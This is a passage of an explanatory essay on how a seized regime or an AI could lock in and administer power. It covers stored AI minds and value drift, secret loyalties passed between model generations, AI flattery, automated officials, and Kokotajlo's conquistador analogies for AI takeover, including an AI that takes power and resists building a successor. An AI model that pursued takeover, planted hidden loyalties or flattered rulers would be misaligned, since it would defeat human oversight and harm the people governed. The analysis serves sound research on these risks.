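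Their first step is to store the ruler's goals in a form that can answer questions. Founders have long left written instructions, but readers can't ask the writers of the Bible what they would have thought about a new technology. A stored mind could answer. It might be a detailed computer emulation of the ruler's brain, if anyone learns to make one. Otherwise it could be an AI system that had spent years questioning the ruler about difficult cases.

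The second step is to keep the stored data intact, which is the easiest part. Suppose a computer keeps three copies of each digit and goes by the majority whenever they disagree. If each copy has a 1% chance of becoming corrupted before the next check, and the corruptions are independent, the chance that at least two fail together is

3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ ≈ 0.0003,

or about 0.03%. With five copies it falls to about 0.001%. Engineers have more efficient methods that achieve the same thing with less storage. A fire or an earthquake could destroy all the copies in one building, so the institution would keep others on different continents and replace any that it lost.

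Third, the institution has to apply its goals to a changing world, and even perfectly preserved data may not help with this. An AI system that runs a country must keep learning, and if its goals are intertwined with the rest of its thinking, as human values seem to be, learning could alter them, a problem called value drift. Finnveden and colleagues propose to limit it by frequently resetting systems to an earlier state that the institution has tested thoroughly. For important decisions, the institution could start up fresh copies of the original mind, explain the situation to each in a different way, and follow the majority.

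### What a majority vote can and cannot correct

Suppose five such judges each have a 10% chance of misreading what the ruler would have wanted, and their mistakes are independent. The majority is wrong only if at least three of them are wrong:

10 × 0.1³ × 0.9² + 5 × 0.1⁴ × 0.9 + 0.1⁵ ≈ 0.0086.

The vote reduces the error rate from 10% to about 0.9%. That may still be too high for an institution meant to last. If it makes one such decision a year, the chance of at least one wrong majority within a century is about 58%. But judges are easy to add, and a panel of eleven would reduce the error rate to about 0.03% and the chance of a wrong majority within a century to about 3%.

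All this depends on the judges making different mistakes, and copies of one mind are likely to make the same ones. If they share every error, five judges are wrong as often as one, 10% of the time. If half of each judge's errors come from a flaw they all share, all five are wrong together 5% of the time, and the majority is wrong about 5.1% of the time. Adding a thousand more judges with the same flaw could not bring the rate below 5%.

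Finnveden and colleagues are aware of this and propose majority votes only to correct drift that is effectively random. Explaining the case to each judge differently should make some of their errors more independent. It wouldn't correct a misunderstanding that the original mind already had when the institution stored it.

### Why perfect copies can still change their meaning

If a ruler in 1900 had ordered the state to keep control of the telegraph forever, even an exact copy of the order would leave it unclear a century later whether the ruler would have wanted control of the internet or only of the remaining telegraph equipment. Someone would have to decide. Goals that refer to a nation, a religion or a family could become just as unclear if that group splits or changes.

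Waking a stored copy of the ruler to settle the matter helps only if the copy understands the question. A copy stored in 2040 and woken in 2140 would need someone to brief it on a hundred years of history. Whoever prepared the briefings might have influence a little like that of the people who governed England for Henry III, who became king in 1216 at the age of nine.

Finnveden and colleagues suggest letting some copies decide how to brief the others, and having less informed copies check the conclusions of better informed ones. If the less informed copies are horrified at those conclusions, the better informed ones may have drifted, or they may have learned something, and the institution would need to know which. A sufficiently cautious institution could avoid the question by refusing to consider any argument that produced such disagreements. It could even halt philosophy and technological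 progress altogether, so that hardly any new cases arose.

That might well work, but it would require great sacrifices. Finnveden and colleagues think it more likely than not that an institution could eliminate practically all the internal drift it wanted to, but they acknowledge they can't identify and rule out every source. They are most confident about a civilisation that stays on Earth and is willing to stagnate.

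### Every new model is a succession

AI companies now replace their leading models every few months. A ruler who depended on AI would face a succession each time, because somebody would have to give the new model the old one's goals. Nobody yet knows how to copy goals directly from one model to another, so developers have to train them in again and can't be sure that the new model has learned them.

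Small risks add up over many replacements. If each replacement has a 1% chance of changing the goals in an important and lasting way, the chance that they survive 100 replacements is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. For that chance to be 90%, the risk per replacement would have to be about 0.1%. At a 1% risk, a ruler who replaced models once a year could expect such a change within a human lifetime or two, and one who replaced them every few months could expect it much sooner.

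Models can pass some traits to other models even when nobody intends it. In 2025 Alex Cloud and colleagues made a language model favor owls and had it write lists of numbers. When they trained a second copy of the same original model on those numbers, it came to favor owls too. Loyalty to a ruler could survive in the same way, but so could a hidden flaw. The effect largely disappeared when the two models were of different types, and a major upgrade usually changes the type.

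People can also break the chain. Anthropic expects to keep revising Claude's constitution, so a later model may have different values because its makers changed their minds. An executive who had each generation of AI build a secret loyalty into the next would need it to succeed every time, and would have to prevent colleagues from changing the method.

Finnveden and colleagues point out that the ruler would face an easier alignment problem than AI companies do. Companies have to align increasingly capable systems while racing their competitors. A ruler without rivals could stop at roughly human-level AI, spend decades studying it, and forbid anything more advanced. Trusted older systems could then examine each new one before it received any power. If alignment still turned out to be too hard, they expect that misaligned AI would end up in charge, so ordinary politics would not return.

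An AI system that had taken power itself would not age, but it would still face replacement. It might be reluctant to build a stronger successor for much the same reason that Elizabeth hesitated to name one. A human ruler has both problems. Medicine might keep the ruler alive, and the ruler might learn to inspect new models well, but either could fail even if the other worked.

### Whether competition would prevent lock-in

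Holden Karnofsky has argued that AI could make this the most important century in history, but in *Weak point in "most important century"* he considers lock-in one of the weakest parts of his case. He accepts that technology could remove many of the things that have upset past regimes, including ageing, the turnover of generations and natural disasters. He is much less sure that it could remove competition between societies, since others can attack or threaten even a government that is stable internally.

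Karnofsky takes this objection from Overcoming Bias, the economist Robin Hanson's blog. As he describes it, competition would fill the world with beings that do almost nothing except work, because populations would grow until survival required it. No ruler would have chosen this outcome, and a ruler who tried to preserve gentler values would lose ground to those who did not. The future might then be fairly predictable, but the founders' goals would not determine it.

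Karnofsky replies that competition might end. The first group to develop very advanced AI could gain a decisive lead, or the major powers could divide up territory and agree to leave each other alone. He also argues that lock-in becomes more likely over time, because a society can lock itself in at any point and may never go back. If the chance of lock-in were only 0.1% a year, the cumulative chance over a thousand years would be about 63%. But this assumes that lock-in is permanent, which is the point in dispute, and Karnofsky says he is far from confident in his reasoning.

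80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism* puts the chance of a lasting totalitarian regime below 1%, using what it calls a highly simplified calculation. One reason to think the chance is low is that it is hard to keep goals fixed while competing with others. A ruler who stops replacing AI models avoids the risk of a bad succession but falls behind any rival who continues. Caplan describes a similar trade-off with human successors. Totalitarian states that coexist with freer ones must let their future leaders learn from the outside world or fall behind it, and what those leaders learn may weaken their faith in the system. A world government would not face that choice, so Caplan regards movement towards one as the great political danger.

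## Administering what has been seized

Even a ruler whose goals never changed would need people or machines to pursue those goals in towns the ruler never saw. Someone who seizes power can issue a decree on the first day, but a village tax collector may not obey it for years.

### Two kinds of state power

In *The autonomous power of the state*, the sociologist Michael Mann (1984) distinguishes two kinds of state power. Despotic power is the range of actions that rulers can take without routine negotiation with other groups in society. Infrastructural power is the capacity to carry out decisions across the whole territory. Mann illustrates despotic power with a Red Queen who can have anyone within reach beheaded. Most historical emperors were in roughly this position. A modern democratic government can't behead its opponents, but it has enough infrastructural power to tax almost every wage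 in the country before the worker receives it.

| | Low infrastructural power | High infrastructural power |
|---|---|---|
| Low despotic power | Feudal: medieval European kingdoms | Bureaucratic: modern democracies |
| High despotic power | Imperial: Assyria, Persia, Rome | Authoritarian: Nazi Germany, the Soviet Union |

A successful coup or conquest brings despotic power almost at once, but infrastructural power usually takes longer. Armies also reach further than administrators. As Mann notes, a ruler can send troops to punish a distant province that withholds tribute, but controlling everyday life there requires soldiers close by and enough surplus food to feed them. Maps of fast-growing empires therefore tend to show the area an army could reach, which may be much larger than the area the ruler governed.

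### Borrowed officials

Conquerors usually keep many of the defeated state's officials, because those officials know who owns which field and which families have paid their taxes, and a conquering army seldom does. A conqueror who rules indirectly leaves local rulers in place and demands taxes and obedience from them, while one who rules directly appoints and dismisses the officials.

Most arrangements lie between direct and indirect rule. In *An Institutional Theory of Direct and Indirect Rule* (2011), Gerring, Ziblatt and colleagues argue that the choice depends partly on how centralised the weaker society already is, with more centralised societies tending to get more indirect rule. They test this on the age of imperialism and on present-day states. One likely reason is that a king whose subjects already obey him can deliver a whole country's taxes in exchange for keeping his throne. Where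 nobody has that authority, the conqueror has to build an administration.

Indirect rule is quick and cheap, but the local ruler keeps part of the revenue and often some troops. Conquerors may therefore use it only until they have learned enough to manage without it. *On the Origins of Direct Rule* describes armed groups in eastern Congo that at first relied on village chiefs to collect taxes. The groups gradually collected more of the taxes themselves and took over the administration of justice from the chiefs.

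Spain's rule in Mexico provides unusually good evidence of how better information changes the way a ruler governs. The Crown at first granted conquistadors and other local elites the right to extract tribute and labour in return for keeping order and sending it revenue. In the 1550s miners began to refine silver with mercury. The Crown monopolised the mercury supply, and miners used mercury in a known ratio to the silver they produced, so the Crown could estimate a district's output from its mercury purchases. Garfias and Sellars (2021), in *Fiscal Legibility and State Development*, find that the share of these grants that the Crown replaced with salaried officials rose by about 15 percentage points more in mining districts than elsewhere.

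Suppose half of all years are good. A hard-working collector delivers high revenue in good years and low revenue in bad ones, while a lazy collector always delivers low revenue. The ruler dismisses anyone who delivers low revenue when reports indicate a good year. If the reports are right 60% of the time, a hard-working collector has a 20% chance of dismissal each year and a lazy one 50%. If they are right 95% of the time, the hard-working collector's risk falls to 2.5%, while the lazy one's stays at 50%. More accurate reports make dismissal a much better threat because they help the ruler tell laziness from bad luck.

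When cochineal, a red dye, became more profitable, its production did not become easier to observe, and Garfias and Sellars find no similar move to direct rule where it was made. This suggests that the Crown did not tighten its control of mining districts simply because silver was valuable. The shift to direct rule in mining districts was smaller where rebellion was a greater danger. Better information helps a ruler replace local intermediaries, but they may still be able to fight back.

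### Orders that go astray

Direct rule still depends on officials with interests of their own. Suppose an order passes through six levels of government, and each level passes it on faithfully 90% of the time, independently of the others. The chance that it arrives intact is

0.9⁶ ≈ 0.53,

or 53%. If each level is faithful 99% of the time, the chance is 94%. The ruler also needs an honest report of what happened, which has to come back up through the same six levels. The chance that both the order and the report survive is about 28% at 90% and about 89% at 99%. A ruler could cut the number of levels to three, but each official would then have more subordinates to supervise and would probably do it less well.

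The Qing dynasty, which ruled China from 1644, divided the country into about 1,500 counties, each under one magistrate. By 1850 an average magistrate governed nearly 300,000 people. When rebels captured the city of Wuchang in 1853, the news took eight days to reach Beijing, about 1,000 kilometres away. *Size and Dynastic Decline* (Sng, 2011) argues that such distances made officials hard to monitor and kept the state poor.

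In this argument, the emperor limits taxes because he fears revolt. Suppose peasants rebel if they lose more than 20% of their income. Near Beijing, where officials dare to steal only 5%, the emperor can tax 15%. In a distant province where officials steal 14%, he can tax only 6%. Economic growth may force him to lower the tax rate further, because officials in a richer county have more to steal.

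Sng finds that land tax per person and the number of counties per unit of area both fell with distance from Beijing. By his estimate, the state's revenue could have fed and clothed 9.6% of the population in 1685 but only 2.3% in 1848. He also cites a calculation that an average magistrate took 30,000 taels of silver a year beyond his official income, which was at most about 2,300. Across 1,500 magistrates, that comes to 45 million taels, more than the roughly 40 million that reached the treasury. These rough figures suggest that the emperor's agents took more from the public than he did. Sng and Moriguchi find that Japan, a much smaller country, taxed more and provided more local public goods per person than China.

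*The Paradox of Power* (Ma and Rubin, 2018) offers a different explanation based on a commitment problem. An absolute ruler can't credibly promise not to confiscate an official's income, so officials want income that the ruler can't see. The ruler pays them little, asks them for little tax and tolerates what they collect on the side. In this model, the ruler may choose not to monitor officials even if monitoring costs nothing, because officials who could hide nothing would refuse to serve.

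The Yongzheng emperor, who reigned from 1723 to 1735, tried to end this arrangement by legalising the surcharges that officials had been collecting and using them to pay salary supplements called "honesty-nourishing silver". This worked at first, but higher levels of government later took the money when they ran short of funds, and many local officials came to resist having their salaries raised.

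Both explanations fit the low taxes, but they have different implications for new technology. If Sng is right, easier monitoring would have made the Qing state much stronger. If Ma and Rubin are right, it would have helped little unless the emperor could also bind himself to leave his officials' pay alone.

### Qin and Qing

The king of Qin conquered six rival states in about nine years and declared himself China's First Emperor in 221 BC. A minister advised him to make his sons kings of the more distant lands. He refused, blaming kings for China's endless wars, and divided the country into 36 regions under officials he appointed. He died in 210 BC. Revolts began the next year, and the dynasty fell within four years of his death.

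He may have imposed direct rule faster than he could staff it. Tong argues something close to this in *State Power and Governance in Early Imperial China*, tracing the collapse to lasting problems: local governments short of resources, slow communication between offices, and social tensions in the conquered territories. In Tong's account, the regime tried to fix these problems, but its reforms also made local government work worse.

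*Appendices for State Power and Governance in Early Imperial China* (Tong, 2023) tabulates excavated records from Qianling, a county in the conquered south. In 216 BC, Qiling, one of the county's districts, had at least eight heads, all of them acting. The county granary had three heads and a temporary stand-in. Documents usually arrived within a day or two, though one about a debt took 207 days. The lack of settled officials therefore seems to have been a bigger problem for Qianling than slow communication. But this was only one county, and an acting head may sometimes have been covering for a colleague who was travelling.

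In the traditional account, the Qin fell because of its rulers' characters. This account comes mainly from the *Shiji*, a history that Sima Qian and his father wrote about a century later under the Han, the dynasty that replaced the Qin. Tong (2021) argues in *Framing the Qin collapse* that they reworked their sources to teach that breaking with ancient practice leads to disaster, and that the Qin emperors wouldn't take advice and their ministers wouldn't give it. Historians can't set the book aside, because it is often the only surviving source, as Pines (2005) notes in *Biases and Their Sources*. But Pines (2015) observes in *The Question of Interpretation* that newly discovered Qin texts often seem to contradict the conventional history.

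Direct rule outlived the Qin. The Han kept the Qin system of counties in the west, gave much of the east to kings, and brought those kingdoms under central control over the following decades. The First Emperor's design may have been workable if he had introduced it more slowly.

When the Manchus, who founded the Qing dynasty, took Beijing in 1644, they instead kept the ministries, counties and civil service examinations of the fallen Ming dynasty and invited its officials to stay at their posts. Their dynasty lasted another 267 years. But relying on people from the old regime was also risky. The Manchus had given large territories in the south to several Chinese generals as a reward for defecting, and these men led a revolt that took until the 1680s to suppress.

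Two cases are too few to show how much the borrowed officials mattered. The Manchus took over a single bureaucracy that had run the whole country for more than 250 years, whereas the First Emperor had to combine seven states that had recently been at war. A usurper who captures a working state is closer to the Manchus' position.

### What frightened people tell a ruler

According to the *Shiji*, the minister Zhao Gao once presented the First Emperor's successor with a deer and called it a horse. Some courtiers agreed, and Zhao Gao later punished those who had said it was a deer. The story may be invented, but it illustrates what the economist Ronald Wintrobe calls the dictator's dilemma in *The Political Economy of Dictatorship* (1998). The more people fear a ruler, the less willing they are to say what they think, so the ruler can't tell who is loyal.

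Suppose 70% of officials are loyal, and all the loyal ones say so. If the disloyal officials feel safe enough that only half of them lie, about 82% of those who profess loyalty mean it. If fear makes 95% of the disloyal lie, about 71% do, so the ruler learns almost nothing by asking. In Wintrobe's account, dictators respond partly by overpaying supporters, so that even those who dislike the regime have a reason to protect it.

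Fear distorts reports about grain as well as loyalty. During China's Great Leap Forward, local officials competed to report impossible harvests. The government announced a 1958 grain harvest of 375 million tonnes, later revised to about 200 million, and took grain from the villages based on such reports. Tens of millions of people died in the famine that followed. Mao Zedong lost some influence but remained in power until his death in 1976. Bad information can be catastrophic for a country without bringing down its ruler, so it is probably a weaker limit on seized power than defection by the army.

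### Machines in place of magistrates

AI systems could serve as officials that are cheap, numerous and easy to monitor. The Qing emperor couldn't simply appoint another 10,000 magistrates, because he would have had 10,000 more people to watch. A ruler with enough computers could run a separate copy of an AI system for every village, record everything each copy did, and test the copies with invented cases. If the same system carried an order from the palace to the taxpayer, the six levels in the earlier example might shrink to one or two.

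AI officials would also remove the difficulty that Ma and Rubin describe. They have no salary for the ruler to confiscate and no family to provide for, so they have no reason to hide income. And if one new source of information helped the Spanish Crown stop relying on many of its intermediaries, a system that could read every bank transfer and land record might do far more.

All this assumes that the machines would obey the ruler, and that the ruler could trust whoever checked them. The outcome also depends heavily on whether the administration was automated before the seizure. A usurper who had to build an automated administration would need existing officials to hand over and explain their records, and those officials could delay or mislead. But if the previous government had already automated its tax offices and courts, whoever gained control of the systems would inherit a working state,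 much as the Manchus did, but with far fewer officials who could resign or revolt. Lawful governments that automate for ordinary reasons may therefore be making seized power easier to hold.

But rulers have rarely kept such tools to themselves. Mann gives the example of writing, which began in Mesopotamia largely as a tool of state officials and helped early empires govern. Once simpler alphabets spread among traders and small city-states, writing strengthened the rulers' rivals. AI could spread in the same way, unless a ruler can stop others from getting the necessary chips.

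### Distorted records and shared mistakes

In *Spirals of Delusion* (2022), Henry Farrell, Abraham Newman and Jeremy Wallace doubt that AI would free dictators from bad information. AI systems learn from data, and in a dictatorship much of that data comes from frightened people. In a democracy, elections and a free press can expose mistakes, though imperfectly. A dictator has fewer such checks and may trust a machine's answer more because it looks neutral.

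The error could also compound. Suppose an AI system predicts that each district's harvest will equal the last one reported, and officials who are afraid to fall short always report 10% more than the prediction. If harvests never change and the first prediction is correct, the reported harvest is 33% too high after three rounds.

There are good reasons to think AI would reduce the problem of false reports to a ruler, though it might not eliminate it. A ruler could check officials' crop reports against satellite images, and AI systems might be more honest than courtiers, who fear being punished for bringing bad news. But satellite images don't show whether a general is loyal, and the people who train the AI may themselves fear the ruler. AI systems can also learn to flatter when they are trained on users' approval, and training one to please a single dictator could make this worse. In April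 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o that had become excessively flattering, and said it had given too much weight to users' short-term feedback.

Copies of one system would also share its errors. Suppose there are 1,500 human magistrates, one per county, and each has an independent 2% chance of badly mishandling an emergency order. About 30 counties would go wrong each time, which a government can usually survive. If 1,500 copies of one AI system had the same 2% chance but always failed together, the chance of at least one nationwide failure over 35 orders would be about even. The ruler could repair a shared fault everywhere at once, but only if the country survived long enough for someone to find it. Using several different systems would reduce the danger but make the administration harder to control.

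Much of what officials know isn't in any record. Qing magistrates relied on clerks who knew which families could pay and which were too well connected to press. The written registers would have been a poor substitute, since the dynasty never carried out a national land survey. An AI system trained on those registers would have learned an inaccurate picture of the country. It could gain local knowledge by dealing with people for long enough, as a new magistrate did, but a usurper might not have the time.

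An AI system that took power itself could staff every ministry with its own copies. It would still inherit records that people had made, and its subjects would have as much reason to deceive it as to deceive a human dictator. It might punish the liars it caught, but fear of punishment would give others more reason to hide what they thought.

### What governments have automated so far

Governments have mostly used AI to assist officials or to choose cases for them to examine. In late 2024 the British government gave 20,000 civil servants Microsoft's Copilot, an AI assistant that drafts and summarises documents. They reported saving an average of 26 minutes a day. But in a 2025 evaluation of its own trial, the Department for Business and Trade found no robust evidence that the time saved had made staff more productive.

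Choosing which contracts or people to investigate has proved harder. In June 2025 the news organisation ProPublica reported on a tool that the Trump administration's cost-cutting team had used to find Department of Veterans Affairs contracts to cancel. The tool read only about the first 10,000 characters of each contract. It valued about 1,100 of them at $34 million each, though some were worth only thousands of dollars. A better model would probably have got the values right, but it still could not have determined from the opening pages how badly a hospital needed a service.

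Amsterdam was much more careful with Slimme Check, a system meant to identify welfare applications that needed investigation. The city tested it for bias, found that it wrongly flagged too many migrants, and corrected it. According to a 2025 investigation by MIT Technology Review, Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper *Trouw*, the corrected system then wrongly flagged too many women and Dutch nationals in a live pilot, and was hardly better than caseworkers at finding the right applications. Officials could see these failures because the city had measured them, and the city abandoned the system, which a usurper's officials might not dare to recommend.

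Albania's AI procurement minister, Diella, was supposed to make public tenders free of corruption. In December 2025 a court ordered house arrest for the head of the state agency that had developed Diella, on suspicion of rigging tenders. The accusation concerned the agency's officials, not Diella's decisions, but people still build these systems and decide what information they receive.

All these systems were weaker than the best ones available by late 2026, so their error rates are a poor guide to the systems a future ruler could use. The behaviour of the people who work with them may change more slowly than the technology. *From Democracies to Autocracies* compares six government AI systems, including Slimme Check, in countries ranging from the United States to China. In both democracies and autocracies, it finds safeguards that fail because the officials meant to check the systems don't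 check them properly. If officials approve whatever a system proposes, a usurper who controls the system may not need to replace them.

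## Resistance and collaboration among the ruled

Officials are useful to a new ruler only if other people obey them. On 13 March 1920, soldiers who opposed the German republic marched into Berlin and declared Wolfgang Kapp, a right-wing politician, chancellor. The elected government fled. But the trade unions called a general strike that stopped the trams and cut off the electricity, senior civil servants ignored Kapp's orders, and the central bank refused to give him money. He gave up after four days, although no army had beaten his troops.

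### Defeating an army and governing a people

An army can win a war by destroying the other side's ability to fight, but governing afterwards depends on millions of people continuing to drive trains, pay taxes and report crimes. No conqueror has enough soldiers to supervise them all. Conquerors therefore need collaborators, local people who help police and administer the rest.

Before the invasion of Iraq in 2003, the US Army's chief of staff, Eric Shinseki, told the Senate that an occupation would take several hundred thousand troops. Donald Rumsfeld, the defence secretary, thought it illogical that an occupation could need as many troops as the war. *Occupational Hazards* (Edelstein, 2004) recounts this dispute and notes that the American occupation of Japan began in 1945 with 450,000 troops. Japan had about 72 million people, or roughly 160 for each soldier. Iraq had about 25 million people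 and 150,000 American troops, which is nearly the same ratio.

The Japanese offered almost no armed resistance to American occupation, whereas Iraq soon had an insurgency and then a civil war. In Japan, the Americans kept the emperor and gave their orders through the existing government, whose police stayed at work. In Iraq, within weeks of taking Baghdad, they disbanded the army and began dismissing members of the ruling Baath party from public jobs. There were other important differences, including the emperor's order to surrender, but the comparison suggests that the number of troops an occupier needs depends heavily on how many local people will help.

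### Occupations and imposed rulers

Edelstein examined 24 occupations since the Napoleonic Wars. He defines an occupation as temporary control of a territory by an occupier that intends from the start to leave. It succeeds if it protects the occupier's interests long after it ends, by enough to make the occupation worthwhile. Seven succeeded, four had mixed results and 13 failed. In his later book, *Occupational Hazards*, he counts seven successes out of 26.

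Six of the original seven successes came at the end of the Second World War and the start of the Cold War. Edelstein thinks occupations tend to succeed when people believe they need help to rebuild, when they and the occupier fear the same enemy, and when they trust the occupier to leave. Five of the seven occupations in which people wanted help succeeded, while 11 of the 13 in which they did not need it failed. Japan was in ruins and feared the Soviet Union. Korea had escaped most of the destruction, and its people wanted independence after decades of Japanese rule, so the American occupiers were much less welcome there than in Japan.

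A usurper who means to stay cannot reassure people by promising to leave. But Edelstein's failure rate covers only occupiers who wanted to go home and leave a friendly government behind. It excludes the conquerors who most resemble such a usurper, including colonial powers, Germany in wartime France, and the Soviet Union, which controlled Eastern Europe for more than 40 years. A ruler willing to stay for decades against people's wishes might do better.

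Installing a local ruler is cheaper than occupying a country, but it also has a poor record. *Catastrophic Success* (Downes, 2023) compiles two centuries of cases in which one country overthrew another's government, and finds that this makes civil war and the violent removal of leaders more likely. Al Majalla's *American-led regime change is usually disastrous*, which draws on an interview with Downes, counts about 120 leaders removed this way between 1816 and 2011. About a third of these regime changes led to civil war within ten years.

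Defeated soldiers sometimes scatter with their weapons and start an insurgency, as in Iraq. Downes and O'Rourke argue in *The Trump administration wants regime change in Iran* (2018) that a new leader who obeys the foreign sponsor may also provoke a revolt at home, while one who obeys the public may lose the sponsor.

Downes and O'Rourke report in *The Regime Change Temptation in Venezuela* that nearly half of the leaders installed by foreign powers later lost office by force. The share is similar in the Archigos data, where 51% of leaders who took office irregularly also left irregularly. The two samples differ, but foreign backing may add little to the risk that leaders already face after taking power outside the rules.

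Some of this danger comes from dismantling the old state. When American forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in January 2026, his vice-president, Delcy Rodríguez, took over and most of the government stayed in place. This avoided an immediate collapse, but only by leaving Maduro's colleagues in office.

### Conquerors who made occupation pay

The political scientist Peter Liberman argues in *Does Conquest Pay?* (1996) that a ruthless conqueror can extract a great deal from a modern economy. People in industrial countries produce far more than they need to survive, so there is more to take, and factories and bank accounts are hard to hide. City dwellers depend on wages and food rations that an occupier can cut off, and anyone who resists alone runs a large risk for little effect.

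Germany's occupation of France fits Liberman's argument. The economic historians Filippo Occhino, Kim Oosterlinck and Eugene White estimate that France's payments to Germany reached roughly a third of French output in 1941 and around half in 1943. Germany managed this with only a few thousand of its own police in France, because about 100,000 French police kept working. Resistance grew after Germany began conscripting French workers, but Allied armies ended the occupation.

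Liberman also discusses the Ruhr, Germany's main coal and steel region, which France and Belgium occupied in January 1923 to enforce the payment of war reparations. Miners and railway workers refused to co-operate, and the German government paid them by printing money. The occupiers expelled many officials and brought in thousands of their own railwaymen to run the trains. Replacing the strikers was slow and expensive, which is why the resistance lasted until September, when the German government called it off. By then the German currency was worthless.

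Zachary and Downes find that the economic benefits of regime change are highly uncertain, and that the lack of a windfall from Iraq was not unusual. This doesn't contradict Liberman, because a country that installs a new government usually has to let it keep most of its revenue, whereas Liberman's conquerors stayed and took what they wanted. For someone who only wants to hold power and collect wealth, his cases are probably a better guide than Edelstein's, though Germany held France for only four years.

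### Civil resistance and its falling success rate

Kapp's opponents used civil resistance, meaning strikes, boycotts, protests and other unarmed ways of refusing to co-operate. Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan compared more than 100 nonviolent campaigns with more than 200 violent ones, nearly all from the twentieth century. The campaigns sought major changes, such as removing a government or driving out an occupier. The nonviolent campaigns succeeded 53% of the time and the violent ones 26%.

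Their explanation is largely that more people will join a movement if it doesn't require them to fight, and that a large movement is likely to include relatives and neighbours of the police. In the original data, every campaign that got at least 3.5% of the population to take part succeeded. Chenoweth has since identified exceptions, including Bahrain, where the monarchy survived a huge uprising in 2011. Many of Bahrain's police came from abroad and had few ties to the crowds, and Saudi Arabia sent troops to support the monarchy.

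The success rate of nonviolent campaigns has fallen since. In *The Lasting Power of Nonviolent Resistance*, an interview in Epicenter, from Harvard's Weatherhead Center, Chenoweth reported preliminary data through 2017 showing a drop from about 50% to 33%. Peace Magazine's *Newsworthy* gives similar figures from her later work, with fewer than 34% of nonviolent revolutions and only 8% of violent ones succeeding since 2010. Both kinds of campaign were failing more often, but nonviolent ones had gone from about twice as successful as violent ones to about four times as successful.

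Harvard's Ash Center gives a bleaker figure on its *Nonviolent Action Lab* page, where it reports that about 90% of mass movements for democracy have been defeated since 2010. That figure covers only movements that demanded democracy, so it isn't directly comparable with the others.

Chenoweth's essay *The Future of Nonviolent Resistance* (2020) attributes the decline partly to governments learning to respond more effectively and partly to the movements themselves. Recent campaigns have been smaller and relied more on street demonstrations, which are easier to organise than strikes but put less pressure on a government. Greater brutality may not be the main cause. Peace Science Digest reports that 92% of nonviolent campaigns faced lethal violence after 2007, up from 80% before, but that mass killings of nonviolent protesters had become less common.

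Most of these campaigns challenged established governments, so they are imperfect evidence about new usurpers. People are also more likely to start a campaign when a government already looks weak, which would make resistance seem more powerful than it is. The figures suggest that mass resistance is a serious danger to rulers, but that most now survive it.

### Myanmar since the 2021 coup

On 1 February 2021 Myanmar's army, led by General Min Aung Hlaing, arrested the leaders of the elected government and took power. Huge crowds protested, and hundreds of thousands of public employees, including doctors, teachers and railway workers, stopped work. The army shot protesters, arrested strikers and evicted their families from state housing. A Carnegie Endowment (2026) review of the past decade lists Myanmar among the places where governments crushed protests.

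Myanmar's army could withstand a strike better than Kapp could because it owned companies and banks. The country also earned foreign currency from offshore natural gas, which takes few workers to produce. Schools, hospitals and tax collection suffered badly, but the generals could still pay their troops.

But after the protests were crushed, many young protesters took up arms, some with training from ethnic armies that had fought the state for decades. In October 2023 three of those armies launched an offensive in the north-east, and in August 2024 they captured the regional military headquarters in Lashio, the first that the army had ever lost. A BBC study later that year estimated that the army fully controlled only 21% of the country's territory, though it still held the main cities.

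The army then recovered some ground with conscripts, drones and air strikes. China, which has pipelines and trade routes in Myanmar, pressed the rebels to stop, and they handed back Lashio in April 2025. The army held elections in stages in December 2025 and January 2026. Its allied party won easily because the army had dissolved the most popular opposition party, and there was no voting in many rebel areas.

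By February 2026 Min Aung Hlaing had lasted five years, longer than most of the coup leaders in Zhu's data. He had met only half of the definition of consolidation. He held the capital and rivals seemed unlikely to remove him soon, but resistance still kept his orders from having any effect in much of the country.

### How a few hundred Spaniards took two empires

Mexico and Peru are the strongest counterexamples to the idea that a population's size protects it. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men, and the Aztec capital, Tenochtitlan, fell in 1521. Francisco Pizarro entered the Inca empire in 1532 with 168 soldiers, captured its ruler, Atahualpa, and occupied the capital, Cuzco, the following year.

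Kokotajlo (2020), in *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover*, argues from these conquests that an AI might not need overwhelming technology to take over the world. The Spaniards had steel, horses and guns, but they often came close to losing. Afonso de Albuquerque used about a thousand men at a time to seize ports around the Indian Ocean for Portugal, sometimes from opponents with more cannons. Kokotajlo, who says he is not a historian, suggests that all three had slightly better technology and more experience dealing with unfamiliar peoples.

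Critics replied that disease accounted for much of the conquerors' success. Kokotajlo at first conceded that the lesson might apply only in times of chaos, but withdrew that concession after reading three histories. Disease and civil war did not contribute to Afonso's success. But Afonso took harbours and did not try to rule the empires behind them, so his case is weaker evidence about governing large populations.

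Population loss from epidemics cannot by itself explain the conquest of Peru. If the Inca empire had 10 million people, they outnumbered Pizarro's men by about 60,000 to one. An epidemic that killed half of them would still have left 30,000 to one. But epidemics also killed rulers. In the 1520s, one probably killed the Inca emperor Huayna Capac and his heir. Two of his other sons then fought a war, and one of them, Atahualpa, had only just won it when Pizarro arrived. In Mexico, smallpox killed the emperor Cuitláhuac in 1520, after the Aztecs had driven the Spaniards out of their capital.

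Local allies were probably even more important. Kokotajlo puts the force that besieged Tenochtitlan in 1521 at about 1,000 Spaniards and between 80,000 and 200,000 native warriors. Many of the warriors came from Tlaxcala, a state that had resisted the Aztecs for generations. In *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest* (2003), the historian Matthew Restall argues that popular accounts have hidden these allies, who had their own reasons to fight. Many of them saw the war as the defeat of an old enemy and the Spaniards as useful allies.

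In a later talk, *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, Kokotajlo describes conquest as "a diplomatic process in which you convince people to obey you". Each victory brings allies for the next battle, so a conqueror doesn't have to defeat everyone at once. Suppose an army can beat any opponent up to twice its size, and half of the defeated soldiers then join it. If each opponent is twice its size, the army doubles with each victory and is about 1,000 times its original size after ten. But it must meet its opponents one at a time, and the first must be small enough to beat. Three opponents, each twice the army's original size, would have stopped the conquest if they had combined at the start.

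The same allies helped the Spaniards govern. In both countries, the Spaniards left many local nobles in place and took over existing systems of tribute and forced labour. They had much more trouble where no empire had already organised people to obey, which suggests that a centralised state is easier to seize whole. The last independent Maya kingdom held out until 1697, and Spain never conquered the Mapuche of southern Chile.

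### What happened to the conquerors of Peru

The men who took Peru did not keep it for long. John Hemming recounts the main events in *The Conquest of the Incas* (1970). The Spaniards recognised Manco Inca, a young half-brother of Atahualpa, as emperor, but treated him so badly that he escaped and besieged Cuzco in 1536 with an enormous army. His forces destroyed several Spanish relief columns but could not retake the city. Thousands of native allies fought for the Spaniards. When Manco retreated, the Spaniards crowned his half-brother Paullu, who served them loyally.

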